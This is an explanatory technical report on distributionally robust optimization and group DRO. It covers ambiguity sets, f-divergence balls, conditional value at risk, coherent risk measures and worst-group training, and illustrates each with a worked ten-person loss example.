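# Distributional robustness and group distributional robustness: how the set of distributions is built, and why the two notions blur

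## What does it mean to be robust to a set of distributions?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a family of methods for making decisions, particularly for training statistical models, that guard against unfavourable probability distributions. The modeller chooses a set of distributions and scores a model by its largest average error under any of them, whereas ordinary methods use its average error under a single distribution. Researchers call this set the ambiguity set or the uncertainty set. In much of the field, it is a neighbourhood around the distribution of the available data. In group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), it comes from a list of subpopulations named beforehand, such as demographic categories.

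### Loss, average loss and weights

A model is a rule with adjustable parameters θ that makes a prediction for each data point. A loss function assigns each prediction a number, which is larger for worse predictions. For a temperature forecast this might be the squared error, and for a classifier it might be 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The expected loss under a distribution P is the average loss, with each data point weighted by its probability under P. The standard training procedure, empirical risk minimization, picks the θ with the lowest average loss on the training data. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes the goal of this procedure as a low expected loss under the same distribution that produced the training data.

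A model can have a low average loss and still do poorly on part of the data. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text. A model trained on Yelp reviews reached a perplexity of 32 on reviews. When the training text was 10% reviews and 90% newswire, the perplexity on reviews rose to 43. Training to minimise average loss favours the common kind of text at the expense of the rare kind.

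Suppose that a model makes one prediction for each of ten people, who all count equally. Seven of them belong to group A and have losses of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 8. The other three belong to group B and have losses of 3, 4 and 5. The mean loss is 2 in A, 4 in B and 2.6 over all ten people. The person with the largest loss is in A, the group with the smaller mean, so searching for high individual losses and comparing group means will lead to different people.

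On a population like this, a distribution is simply a way of dividing a total weight of 1 among the ten people. The data distribution P gives each of them one tenth, and another distribution Q may divide the total differently. The weight function r = dQ/dP records the difference: for each person it is the probability under Q divided by the probability under P. A value of 2 means that the person counts twice as much under Q as under P, and a value of 0 means that the person drops out. Weight functions are never negative, and their mean under P is always 1, because the probabilities under Q must add up to 1 as well. Expected losses under Q then become weighted averages under P:

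E_Q[loss] = E_P[r × loss]

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe this as a game in which an adversary chooses the weights r on the losses to maximize their average, and the learner minimizes that maximum. For the ten people, the weights that correspond to each group on its own are as follows.

| | Loss | r when Q = P | r when Q is group A | r when Q is group B |
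|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six people in A | 1 each | 1 | 10/7 | 0 |
| Seventh person in A | 8 | 1 | 10/7 | 0 |
| Three people in B | 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 0 | 10/3 |
| Expected loss under Q | | 2.6 | 2 | 4 |

### The worst-case objective

Let U be the ambiguity set. The objective of DRO is

min over θ of sup over Q in U of E_Q[loss of θ]

where "sup" stands for supremum, the largest value or, if no distribution attains it, the smallest upper bound. The inner step holds the model fixed and finds the distribution in U that is least favourable to it. The outer step chooses the model whose least favourable case is mildest. To judge an existing model, the inner step is enough. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, restrict themselves to this task on purpose, partly because robust training is hard to scale to large neural networks. The ten-person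 example is also a case of judging, since its losses are already given. Training would change them.

Oren and colleagues point out that the expected loss under any distribution in U cannot exceed the worst case over U. If the data from the model's future users follow some distribution in U, their average loss is therefore at most this worst case, even if nobody knew in advance which distribution it would be. The objective gives no such bound for distributions outside U.

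The worst case depends on which distributions U contains. If U contains only P, the worst case for the ten people is 2.6, the ordinary average. If U contains the distribution of group A and the distribution of group B, the worst case is 4. If U contains every possible distribution over the ten people, the worst case is 8, because the least favourable distribution places all its weight on the seventh person in group A. Only U changes between these calculations, but it changes whose losses determine the worst case. The last choice removes probability from the problem. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) show in their survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, that this choice amounts to classical robust optimization, which prepares for the single worst outcome.

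A larger set gives a broader guarantee, but Sagawa and colleagues warn that a general family of distributions can produce overly pessimistic models optimized for implausible cases. Słowik and Bottou (2022) go further in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*. They argue that DRO does not really solve the problem but moves important parts of it into the way the objective is formulated, including whether to correct for some distributions being intrinsically harder than others. This seems right as a description of the mathematics, but it is less damaging as a criticism, since a modeller who writes down U has at least stated an assumption that others can dispute.

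The appropriate set also depends on why P is not sufficient. P may be only an estimate from a limited sample, in which case the set can shrink as data accumulate. Kuhn and colleagues describe conditions under which the robust problem eventually turns into the ordinary one. The model may instead be meant for a different population from the one that supplied the data. More data from the old population do not remove that concern, so Hu and colleagues keep the size of their set constant as the sample grows. A modeller may also know P exactly and still object to the average as a standard, because it allows good results for many people to offset bad results for a few. Fröhlich and Williamson (2022), in *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, observe that robustness to a changed distribution and fairness between subgroups fit the same mathematical formalism, although they look like different problems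 at first. In that formalism, Q can represent either a predicted future population or some of the people already present.

### Subpopulations and named groups

The second of these readings requires a definition of a subpopulation. Li and colleagues define it as a mixture component of the data distribution. A distribution Q is a subpopulation of P with share a if

P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′

for some other distribution Q′. In words, the whole population consists of a fraction a that follows Q and a remainder that follows Q′. Group B satisfies the definition with a = 0.3, where Q gives each of its three members a probability of one third and Q′ is the distribution of group A. So do the three people with losses of 8, 5 and 4, whose mean loss is 17/3, or about 5.67. One of them comes from group A and two from group B, and no label marks them out as belonging together.

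Membership can also be partial. If each of the ten people stands for a tenth of a much larger population, a subpopulation may include everyone in group B and half of the people whom the seventh member of group A represents. Its share is then 0.35 and its mean loss is (3 + 4 + 5 + 4)/3.5, or about 4.57. The only restriction is that a subpopulation cannot include more of anyone than the population contains. Oren and colleagues write this as the condition that a times the probability under Q never exceeds the probability under P, or equivalently that no weight r is larger than 1/a. With a = 0.3, group B's weights of 10/3 are exactly at this limit.

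A named group is a subpopulation in the sense of Li and colleagues that meets two further requirements. It is defined by an attribute recorded in the data, and someone chose that attribute before looking at the losses. Most subpopulations don't meet these requirements. The attribute may be a demographic category or a combination, such as a label and a background. In one of their datasets, Sagawa and colleagues group photographs of birds by the type of bird and the scenery behind it. The smallest of the four groups, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

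Li and colleagues object to defining groups in advance, because it is hard to identify the people for whom a model will perform worst. Their situation often depends on a combination of variables such as race, income and gender. Oren and colleagues object to considering arbitrary subpopulations. In a collection of text, the worst-off subpopulation may consist of the most unusual sentences, including ungrammatical ones, and learning to predict those does little to improve a model.

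Some ambiguity sets, such as Wasserstein balls, move probability instead of reweighting the population. A Wasserstein ball contains the distributions that can be made from P by moving probability from place to place, with a limit on how much moves and how far. Kuhn and colleagues compare this to reshaping one pile of sand into another. In *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*, Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023) contrast changing the likelihoods of outcomes with changing the outcomes themselves. Reweighting can make the person with a loss of 4 count twice, while a distribution in a Wasserstein ball can replace that person's record with a slightly different one, which nobody in the population has and on which the model may do worse. No weight function on the original ten people describes the result, so the subpopulation reading does not apply directly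 to Wasserstein balls.

### Origins of the two approaches

The worst-case objective comes from operations research. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock before knowing the demand. Scarf assumed that the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand, and looked for the best order under the worst distribution with those values. Many later studies also built their sets from means, variances and similar quantities. Very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so such a set includes implausible distributions even when plenty of data could rule them out. In 2013 Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues proposed sets of distributions close to a reference distribution, usually that of the observed data. These sets include the f-divergence balls that are now common. By then, finance researchers had arrived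 at the same mathematics by studying how to measure risk. In 1999 Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed axioms for a coherent risk measure, a rule that summarizes an uncertain loss in one number. Their work and Freddy Delbaen's in 2002 showed that, under a technical continuity condition, every such rule is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions.

The term "distributional robustness" predates its current use in machine learning and once had a different emphasis. According to Kuhn and colleagues, Peter Huber coined it in 1981 for methods that make sound decisions despite outliers. A statistician in that tradition might suspect that the loss of 8 is a data error and reduce its influence, whereas a worst-case objective tends to increase it. The two traditions are still related, because many estimators from robust statistics result from replacing the worst distribution in the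 set with the best one.

Group DRO emerged in machine learning between about 2018 and 2020. Hu and colleagues (2018) concluded that f-divergence balls give the adversary too much freedom in classification, and proposed that users group the training data according to the changes they expect. Oren and colleagues applied a similar idea to topics in text. Sagawa and colleagues then trained large neural networks to minimize the largest expected loss over a list of named groups. Sagawa and colleagues credit the setting to the two earlier papers, whereas *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) cites Oren and Sagawa for it.

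### Two choices of set, one description

The two approaches are easy to distinguish by their definitions, but much harder to distinguish by descriptions of what they achieve. Słowik and Bottou present the neighbourhood of the training distribution and the list of identified subpopulations as separate choices for the set of distributions in the same objective, and Zhang and colleagues contrast group DRO with what they call traditional DRO. But Słowik and Bottou also summarize DRO in general as minimizing the worst expected risk across subpopulations. Oren and colleagues say that conditional value at risk, a risk measure that requires no group labels, ensures uniformly good performance across subpopulations, and Zhang and colleagues present DRO over a neighbourhood as a remedy for high error on minority subpopulations.

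In the ten-person example, however, these descriptions refer to different people. Comparing the named groups identifies group B, with a mean loss of 4. Searching without labels for the worst-off three tenths of the population identifies the people with losses of 8, 5 and 4, with a mean of about 5.67. Both selections contain three people, and both are subpopulations by Li and colleagues' definition. A modeller who used either one could truthfully claim to have protected the worst-off subpopulation, but only the second selection includes the person with a loss of 8.

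## How is the set built when no groups are named?

Finding the worst-off three tenths of the ten people required only their losses and a cap on the weights. Without group labels, a modeller can build a set of distributions directly, by including every distribution within a chosen distance of P, or indirectly, by choosing a risk measure and finding the set of distributions over which it takes the worst case. Both methods produce many of the same sets, including the one used in the three-tenths calculation.

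### Balls around the data distribution

An f-divergence measures how far a weight function r departs from 1. The modeller chooses a convex function f with f(1) = 0, applies it to every person's weight and takes the average:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(r)], where r = dQ/dP

The weights have mean 1 and f is convex, so the average is never negative, and it is 0 when Q = P. The f-divergence ball of radius ρ contains every Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. In terms of weights, it contains every r that satisfies three conditions:

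r ≥ 0, E_P[r] = 1, E_P[f(r)] ≤ ρ

The word "ball" is slightly loose, because exchanging P and Q usually changes the divergence. Two choices of f dominate the literature:

- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: f(t) = t log t − t + 1
- chi-squared divergence: f(t) = (t − 1)²

Some authors write the KL function as t log t, without the −t + 1. Those extra terms average to zero when the weights have mean 1, so both versions give the same divergence. The chi-squared divergence is the variance of the weights, which equals E[r²] − 1. Group B has weights of 10/3 on three tenths of the population and 0 on the rest, so its mean squared weight is 0.3 × (10/3)² = 10/3 and its chi-squared divergence from P is 7/3. Its KL divergence is log(10/3), or about 1.20.

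Both functions belong to the Cressie–Read family, which has an adjustable exponent k:

f_k(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1) / (k(k − 1))

Letting k approach 1 gives KL, and k = 2 gives half the chi-squared function above. For k above 1, bounding the divergence by ρ is equivalent to bounding a moment of the weights, E[r^k] ≤ 1 + k(k − 1)ρ, as *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) states. A larger k penalizes large weights more heavily. The factor of one half often causes confusion. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) includes it in the chi-squared divergence, so a radius of 7/6 there describes the same ball as a radius of 7/3 here.

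### What the radius controls

At radius 0 the ball contains only P, and the worst case is the ordinary mean. For the chi-squared ball there is a simple formula for what happens next. The least favourable weights are a straight-line function of the loss, r = 1 + c(ℓ − mean), where ℓ is a person's loss and the slope c is as steep as the radius permits. The worst-case expected loss is then

mean + √(ρ × variance of the losses)

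The ten losses have mean 2.6 and variance 5.24, so a radius of 1 gives a worst-case loss of 2.6 + √5.24, or about 4.89. The formula holds up to a radius of about 2.05, where the people with the smallest loss reach zero weight. At a radius of 9, all the weight can go to the person with a loss of 8, and the worst case stops growing.

If sampling error is the only concern, the set can shrink as data accumulate, with a radius of ρ/n for n data points. The worst case then becomes

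mean + √ρ × (standard deviation of the losses / √n)

which is the sample mean plus a multiple of its standard error. Duchi and Namkoong describe earlier work that uses such a shrinking radius to build confidence bounds for the average loss in the population. With ρ = 1 and the ten people as the sample, the value is 3.32. With a thousand people and the same mix of losses, it is 2.67.

Hu and colleagues use a fixed radius to guard against a change in the population itself. With a fixed radius of 1, the worst case is 4.89 for ten people and also for a thousand people with the same mix of losses. The two kinds of set look identical on a single dataset.

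Keeping the radius fixed can increase the amount of data needed, depending on the exponent k. Duchi and Namkoong bound how far the trained model's worst-case loss exceeds the best achievable one. For k of 2 or more, their bound shrinks as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. For k = 1.5 it shrinks only as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as much data instead of four. They also prove lower bounds showing that no method can do essentially better in the worst case. The rate is slower for small exponents because the ball then permits very large weights on rare losses, and a sample contains little information about those. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) studies how many examples a learner needs to come close to the best worst-case risk in a given class of classifiers.

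### The dual problem and the adversary's weights

Searching through all weight functions in a ball would be slow, especially if training has to repeat the search whenever the model changes. There is a dual problem, a minimization with the same value as the search for the worst distribution, that involves only one unknown number in the chi-squared case. Write (x)₊ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. For any number η and any weight function r in the chi-squared ball,

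E[rℓ] = η + E[r(ℓ − η)]

≤ η + E[r(ℓ − η)₊]

≤ η + √E[r²] × √E[(ℓ − η)₊²]

≤ η + √(1 + ρ) × √E[(ℓ − η)₊²]

The first line holds because r has mean 1. The second discards negative terms, which is safe because r is never negative. The third is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the fourth uses the radius. Every η therefore gives an upper bound on the worst case, and the lowest of these bounds turns out to be exact:

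worst case = min over η of { η + √(1 + ρ) × √E[(ℓ − η)₊²] }

For the inequalities to become equalities, r must be zero for everyone whose loss is below η, proportional to ℓ − η for everyone above it, and large enough to reach the radius limit. These conditions determine the adversary's weights.

Duchi and Namkoong derive the formula from a more general one, which works for any f and introduces a second unknown, λ, as the price of using up the radius:

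min over λ ≥ 0 and η of { E[λ f*((ℓ − η)/λ)] + λρ + η }

Here f*(s) is the largest value of st − f(t) over all t ≥ 0. For the chi-squared function, f*(s) = (1 + s/2)₊² − 1. Substituting this and replacing η by η + 2λ leaves

E[(ℓ − η)₊²]/(4λ) + λ(1 + ρ) + η

The best λ is ½√(E[(ℓ − η)₊²]/(1 + ρ)), and substituting it gives the one-variable formula again. *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control* (2025) applies the same shift and minimization to the whole Cressie–Read family, with rewards in place of losses.

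With a radius of 7/3, group B lies exactly on the edge of the ball. The best η for the ten people is about 1.76, which falls between the losses of 1 and the loss of 3. The six people with a loss of 1 therefore get no weight. The others get about 0.77 for each unit by which their loss exceeds 1.76, which comes to 4.81 for the loss of 8, 2.50 for the loss of 5, 1.73 for the loss of 4 and 0.96 for the loss of 3. The expected loss under these weights is

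(4.81 × 8 + 2.50 × 5 + 1.73 × 4 + 0.96 × 3)/10 ≈ 6.08

The dual gives the same answer, since 1.76 + √(10/3) × √5.6 is also about 6.08. The person with a loss of 3 is in group B and has slightly less weight than in the ordinary average.

For the KL ball the adversary's weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/λ), and the dual is

min over λ > 0 of { λρ + λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)] }

Exponential weights never reach zero, so the six people with a loss of 1 keep a little influence. At high losses, these weights also rise much faster than those from the chi-squared ball, which grow linearly with the loss.

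In training, the worst-case weights change whenever the losses do. For small datasets, Duchi and Namkoong minimize the dual over θ and η together, which is a convex problem if the loss is convex in θ. For larger datasets, they compute the worst-case weights at every step and then adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss. The gradient formula is the same as in ordinary training, except that these weights replace the equal ones.

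### Starting from a rule for scoring losses

To start from a risk measure instead, let R be a rule that assigns a number to every possible assignment of losses to the population. It is a coherent risk measure if it satisfies four axioms, which Fröhlich and Williamson state for losses as follows, apart from a small difference in the last:

- Monotonicity: if X ≤ Y for every person, then R(X) ≤ R(Y).
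- Translation equivariance: R(X + c) = R(X) + c for every constant c.
- Positive homogeneity: R(aX) = a R(X) for every a > 0.
- Convexity: R((1 − t)X + tY) ≤ (1 − t)R(X) + tR(Y) for every t between 0 and 1.

Fröhlich and Williamson list subadditivity, R(X + Y) ≤ R(X) + R(Y), instead of convexity. The two are equivalent when positive homogeneity holds. In finance, subadditivity means combining two positions never creates extra risk, because one may offset the other. Translation equivariance means adding a guaranteed loss of one euro raises the risk by one euro.

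Some familiar summaries, such as value at risk, fail these tests. Value at risk at one tenth is the smallest number that at most a tenth of the losses exceed. Suppose that X is a loss of 10 for one of ten people and 0 for the rest, and that Y is the same but with a different person bearing the loss. X and Y each have a value at risk of 0. Their sum gives two people a loss of 10, so its value at risk is 10 and subadditivity fails. Banking regulators nevertheless relied on value at risk under the Basel II rules. Basel III adopted expected shortfall, another name for conditional value at risk (Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues, 2025, *Coherent estimation of risk measures*).

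The axioms do not mention probability distributions other than P, yet they lead to the worst-case expectations of Artzner and Delbaen. Ang, Sun and Yao (2015), in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*, state this result, the envelope theorem, for losses with finite variance. Under a technical closedness condition, R is coherent if and only if there is a nonempty closed convex set 𝓔 of weight functions with

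R(X) = sup over r in 𝓔 of E[rX]

R uniquely determines the set 𝓔, its envelope, which consists of every weight function r for which E[rX] ≤ R(X) for all X. According to Ang and colleagues, Peter Huber had published a version for finite populations by 1981, long before anyone defined coherent risk measures.

One direction of the theorem holds because each weighted average E[rX] satisfies all four axioms, and taking the largest of many such averages preserves them. So any ambiguity set made of reweightings of P defines a coherent risk measure, even if the set is not convex. Adding the missing mixtures cannot raise the worst case, because the expected loss under a mixture of two distributions lies between their two expected losses. The other direction uses the fact from convex geometry that a closed, convex, positively homogeneous function is the pointwise maximum of the linear functions that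 lie below it. Here, each linear function is a weighted average with weights r.

Monotonicity and translation equivariance then ensure that r is a weight function. If r were negative for someone, a loss of −1 for that person and 0 for everyone else would have a positive weighted average. But the weighted average can't exceed R, and monotonicity implies that R is at most 0 when no one has a positive loss. The mean of r must be 1 because a loss of 1 for everyone has R = 1, which gives E[r] ≤ 1, and a loss of −1 for everyone has R = −1, which gives E[r] ≥ 1.

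The chi-squared ball shows why the weights must not be negative. At a radius of 7/3, the formula mean + √(ρ × variance) gives about 6.10, slightly more than the true worst case of 6.08. To reach 6.10, the adversary would have to give each of the six people with a loss of 1 a weight of about −0.07, and making their predictions a little worse would then improve the model's score. Because the formula allows negative weights, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is not a coherent risk measure, although it agrees with one as long as the radius is small.

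### Conditional value at risk

The best-known coherent risk measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR). At level α, it is the mean loss of the worst-off fraction α of the population. For the ten people, CVaR at level 0.3 is (8 + 5 + 4)/3 ≈ 5.67, the same value found earlier.

When α does not correspond to a whole number of people, the last person in the tail counts only in part. At α = 0.35, the tail includes half of the person with a loss of 3, so CVaR is (8 + 5 + 4 + 1.5)/3.5, or about 5.29. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the largest loss. Several authors write 1 − α where this report writes α, so their CVaR at 0.7 is CVaR at 0.3 here. Aichele and colleagues also count profits as positive, which reverses the signs.

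The tail mean is the easiest form to understand, but two others are more useful in proofs and computation. One is a minimization formula that R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published in 2000:

CVaR_α = min over η of { η + E[(ℓ − η)₊]/α }

In the example, every η from 3 to 4 is optimal. For instance, η = 4 gives 4 + 0.5/0.3 and η = 3 gives 3 + 0.8/0.3, both about 5.67. Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, interpret η as cash paid in advance and (ℓ − η)₊/α as the penalty for any loss it does not cover. They also note the practical advantage that a modeller can minimize over the decision and η at the same time, using an ordinary average over scenarios.

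The remaining form is the envelope:

0 ≤ r ≤ 1/α, E[r] = 1

Ang and colleagues connect it to the minimization formula with an argument like the one for the chi-squared dual. For any η and any r in the envelope,

E[rℓ] = η + E[r(ℓ − η)] ≤ η + E[r(ℓ − η)₊] ≤ η + E[(ℓ − η)₊]/α

The weighted average reaches the bound when everyone with a loss above η gets the maximum weight of 1/α, everyone below η gets zero, and people exactly at η get enough to bring the mean weight to 1. In the example, the people with losses of 8, 5 and 4 each get a weight of 10/3, and the weighted average is again the tail mean. The cap of 1/α is also the condition that makes Q a subpopulation with a share of α.

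### Where the two approaches meet

CVaR is the worst case over an f-divergence ball. Let f(t) be 0 for t between 0 and 1/α, and infinite for larger t. Any weight above 1/α then makes the divergence infinite, and all other weights add nothing to it, so the ball of any finite radius is exactly the CVaR envelope. Carmon and Hausler (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration*, present CVaR and the chi-squared ball as two choices of f in one problem. Duchi and Namkoong obtain CVaR as the k = ∞ limit of their family of duals.

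More generally, every f-divergence ball gives a coherent risk measure, because the ball is a set of weight functions. The measure is also law-invariant, which means that it gives the same number to any two assignments of losses that have the same distribution under P. For ten people who count equally, exchanging losses between people has no effect, which is how Aichele and colleagues define law invariance for a sample. If the person with a loss of 8 exchanged losses with the person in group B whose loss is 3, CVaR at 0.3 would still be 5.67.

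The chi-squared and KL values would not change either. The constraint E[f(r)] ≤ ρ depends on the sizes of the weights but not on which examples receive them. If we swap losses between examples, the adversary can swap the corresponding weights, stay in the ball and obtain the same expected loss. The dual formulas show the same, because the losses enter them only through averages such as E[(ℓ − η)₊²].

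A coherent measure need not be law invariant. Ang and colleagues describe a coherent measure that divides the population into fixed parts, finds the largest loss in each part, and averages these maxima, weighted by the parts' sizes. Dividing the ten people into A and B gives 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1. Swapping the 8 and the 3 changes the result to 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.5, although the ten losses are the same.

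A modeller can also use a divergence as a penalty instead of a limit. The adversary then chooses any weights, and pays for large departures from P:

sup over r of { E[rℓ] − λE[f(r)] }

Carmon and Hausler mainly develop their algorithms for the penalized version. For a fixed λ, this version is convex and law-invariant but usually not coherent. With a KL penalty it becomes the entropic risk measure, λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)]. For the ten people with λ = 2, this is about 4.36, but doubling all their losses raises it to about 11.55 instead of 8.72, so it is not positively homogeneous. Changing the units of the loss therefore changes the amount of caution, which doesn't happen with a ball of fixed radius. Blier-Wong and colleagues report that, among measures of this penalized type, only mixtures of the mean and CVaR are positively homogeneous.

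### How the divergence sets the response to extreme losses

CVaR at 0.3, the chi-squared ball of radius 7/3 and the KL ball of radius log(10/3) all just allow an adversary to concentrate the whole weight evenly on three tenths of the population. They still give different answers for the ten people:

| | CVaR at 0.3 | Chi-squared, radius 7/3 | KL, radius 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the loss of 8 | 3.33 | 4.81 | 7.11 |
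| Weight on the loss of 5 | 3.33 | 2.50 | 1.20 |
| Weight on the loss of 4 | 3.33 | 1.73 | 0.66 |
| Weight on the loss of 3 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Weight on each loss of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Worst-case expected loss | 5.67 | 6.08 | 6.72 |

The order of the results in the last row does not depend on these particular losses. Every weight function satisfies

E[r log r] ≤ log E[r²] ≤ log(max r)

so any weights that respect the CVaR cap also lie in the chi-squared ball, and any weights in the chi-squared ball also lie in the KL ball. A larger set can only have an equal or larger worst case. With KL, more than 70% of the total weight goes to the person with a loss of 8. The result is close to judging the model by a single person, even though the ball has the same relation to group B as the other two sets.

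*Tailoring to the Tails* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2022) studies this difference between divergences and shows that choosing f amounts to choosing a tail sensitivity, meaning how strongly the risk measure responds to rare, extreme losses. The function f determines how large the weights in the ball can become, and on how small a part of the population. A loss that is 1 if some event occurs and 0 otherwise makes this easy to examine, because its worst-case expectation is the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives to the event.

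If an event has probability p under P, the largest probability it can have is p/α in the CVaR set and p + √(ρp(1 − p)) in the chi-squared ball, as long as these values do not exceed 1. The KL ball has no equally simple formula, but for very rare events its maximum shrinks only about as fast as 1/log(1/p). With the settings in the table, an event with probability 0.1% under P can reach 0.33% under CVaR, 4.9% under chi-squared and about 26% under KL. An event with probability 30% under P can reach 100% in all three sets. A modeller who set the radius by considering only large parts of the population would not notice that the sets differ.

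Fröhlich and Williamson require f(t)/t to grow without limit, which rules out some common divergences, such as total variation, where f(t) = |t − 1|/2. A total variation ball allows the adversary to add probability ρ to any event, however rare, so part of the worst-case expectation always comes from the most extreme losses possible.

These worst cases are always finite on a finite dataset, but they can be infinite on the population behind it. CVaR is finite if the mean loss is finite, and the chi-squared worst case is finite if the mean squared loss is. Duchi and Namkoong note that the KL worst case is finite only if E[exp(ℓ/λ)] is finite for some λ. Fröhlich and Williamson accordingly connect KL balls with subexponential losses, whose tails fall off at least as fast as an exponential distribution's. Lognormal losses have finite mean and variance but heavier tails, so the KL worst case on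 samples from them has no finite limit and tends to rise as larger losses appear.

Researchers in financial risk saw this dependence on the reference distribution as a problem well before most machine learning work on f-divergence balls. *What's in a ball?* (2015) reports that KL balls around light-tailed models include distributions with a wide range of tail behaviour, whereas polynomial divergences, which grow like a power of the weights, suit models with power-law tails. *The Joint Impact of F-Divergences and Reference Models* finds both inadequate for moderately heavy tails such as the lognormal. One proposed remedy is to combine two or more divergences so that the set suits the sensitivity of the particular risk measure (*Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures*, 2024).

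The exponent also affects trained models. In a simulation, Duchi and Namkoong fitted linear classifiers to 100 points with a fixed radius of 0.5 and exponents of 1.5, 2 and 4, then rotated the true boundary between the classes. Ordinary training had the lowest average loss when the boundary did not move, and training with an exponent of 1.5 had the lowest when the boundary moved far. Duchi and Namkoong consider a general theory of how to choose f and ρ an open question.

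The data are of limited help in making this choice, because extreme losses are rare and a sample may contain none. Fröhlich and Williamson point out that the tail in a finite sample can be much lighter than the true one, which is a reason to plan for a heavier tail than the data show. They propose specifying a reference distribution with the tail behaviour the modeller wants to guard against, and deriving the divergence from it. They add that when each loss belongs to a person, a tail event is an individual with an extreme loss. For the ten people, choosing between CVaR and KL largely means deciding whether the person with a loss of 8 should have a third of the total weight or nearly three quarters.

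## How is the set built when groups are named?

In group DRO, the ambiguity set contains only distributions in which the members of each group share its weight equally. Once a modeller has named groups A and B, the person with a loss of 8 can therefore receive at most a seventh of the total weight. Sagawa and colleagues gave the method its usual form, and most later papers use their definitions.

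### Mixtures of the groups

Each training example is a triple (x, y, g), where x is an input such as a photograph, y is its correct label and g is the group the example belongs to. Training uses g, but the trained model predicts y from x alone. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, consider this important in areas such as credit and insurance, where the law may forbid a model to use a protected attribute as an input.

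Let P_1, …, P_m be the distributions of the m groups. The ambiguity set contains every mixture

Q = q_1 P_1 + … + q_m P_m, with every q_g ≥ 0 and q_1 + … + q_m = 1

The possible values of q form a simplex, which is a line segment for two groups and a triangle for three. Each mixture describes a population in which the groups' shares change but the distribution within each group stays the same. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example in which patients are grouped by the combination of tests their doctors ordered. The groups' shares depend on which tests doctors tended to order at the time, so they may change as clinical practice does.

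If L_g is the mean loss in group g, the expected loss under a mixture is q_1 L_1 + … + q_m L_m. This is linear in q, so moving weight towards the group with the largest mean never lowers it, and the maximum lies at a corner of the simplex, where a single group has all the weight. For the ten people, giving group B a share of q produces an expected loss of

2(1 − q) + 4q = 2 + 2q

The actual share of 0.3 gives the ordinary mean of 2.6, and q = 1 gives the worst case of 4. A search over infinitely many mixtures therefore reduces to comparing m averages, and the objective becomes

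min over θ of max over g of E[loss of θ | group g]

### The envelope of the worst-group loss

Weight functions describe the same set. Let p_g be the share of group g, and let 1_g be its indicator, which is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The weight function that selects group g is 1_g/p_g. The mixtures correspond to the convex hull of these functions:

𝓔 = { Σ q_g 1_g/p_g : q in the simplex }

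For the ten people, the members of A all have the weight q_A/0.7 and the members of B all have the weight q_B/0.3.

This is the envelope of the worst-group loss. Ang and colleagues prove that the envelope of the maximum of finitely many finite coherent risk measures is the convex hull of the union of their envelopes. The envelope of a single group's mean loss contains only 1_g/p_g. The worst-group loss is a coherent risk measure, like every worst case over reweightings of P, but it is not law-invariant. If the person with a loss of 8 swapped losses with the person in B whose loss is 3, the worst-group loss would rise from 4 to 5.67.

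Sagawa and colleagues describe their set as wider than a typical divergence ball but with fewer degrees of freedom. The mixtures of A and B form a line segment that extends to group B, whose chi-squared divergence from P is 7/3. The chi-squared ball of that radius contains the whole segment but lets the weights vary from person to person, so its worst case is 6.08, compared with 4 for the segment.

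A ball can even reproduce group DRO exactly if the modeller chooses the distances for that purpose. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) does this for groups of equal size, using a ball in Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares distributions by the distances between points within each one. The reference distribution has n points, all at distance 1 from one another. The group labels are used to set the distances between data points, so that n data points can match this pattern only if they form a complete group. At radius 0, the ball therefore contains only the groups.

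### Choosing the groups

Sagawa and colleagues form groups by crossing the label with an attribute that they suspect of a spurious correlation, meaning an association that holds for most of the training data but not in general. They used three datasets:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Waterbird or landbird | Blond or dark hair | Second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither |
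| Suspected attribute | Water or land background | Male or female | Negation word or none |
| Number of groups | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Training examples | 4,795 | 162,770 | 206,175 |
| Smallest group | 56 waterbirds on land | 1,387 blond men | 1,521 pairs with a negation in which the second sentence follows |

The Waterbirds dataset was made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. A classifier that looked only at the background would be right on about 98% of the land images and 85% of the water images, so it would look acceptable if the images were grouped by background alone. If they are grouped by both bird type and background, its accuracy is 0% on waterbirds on land and on landbirds on water.

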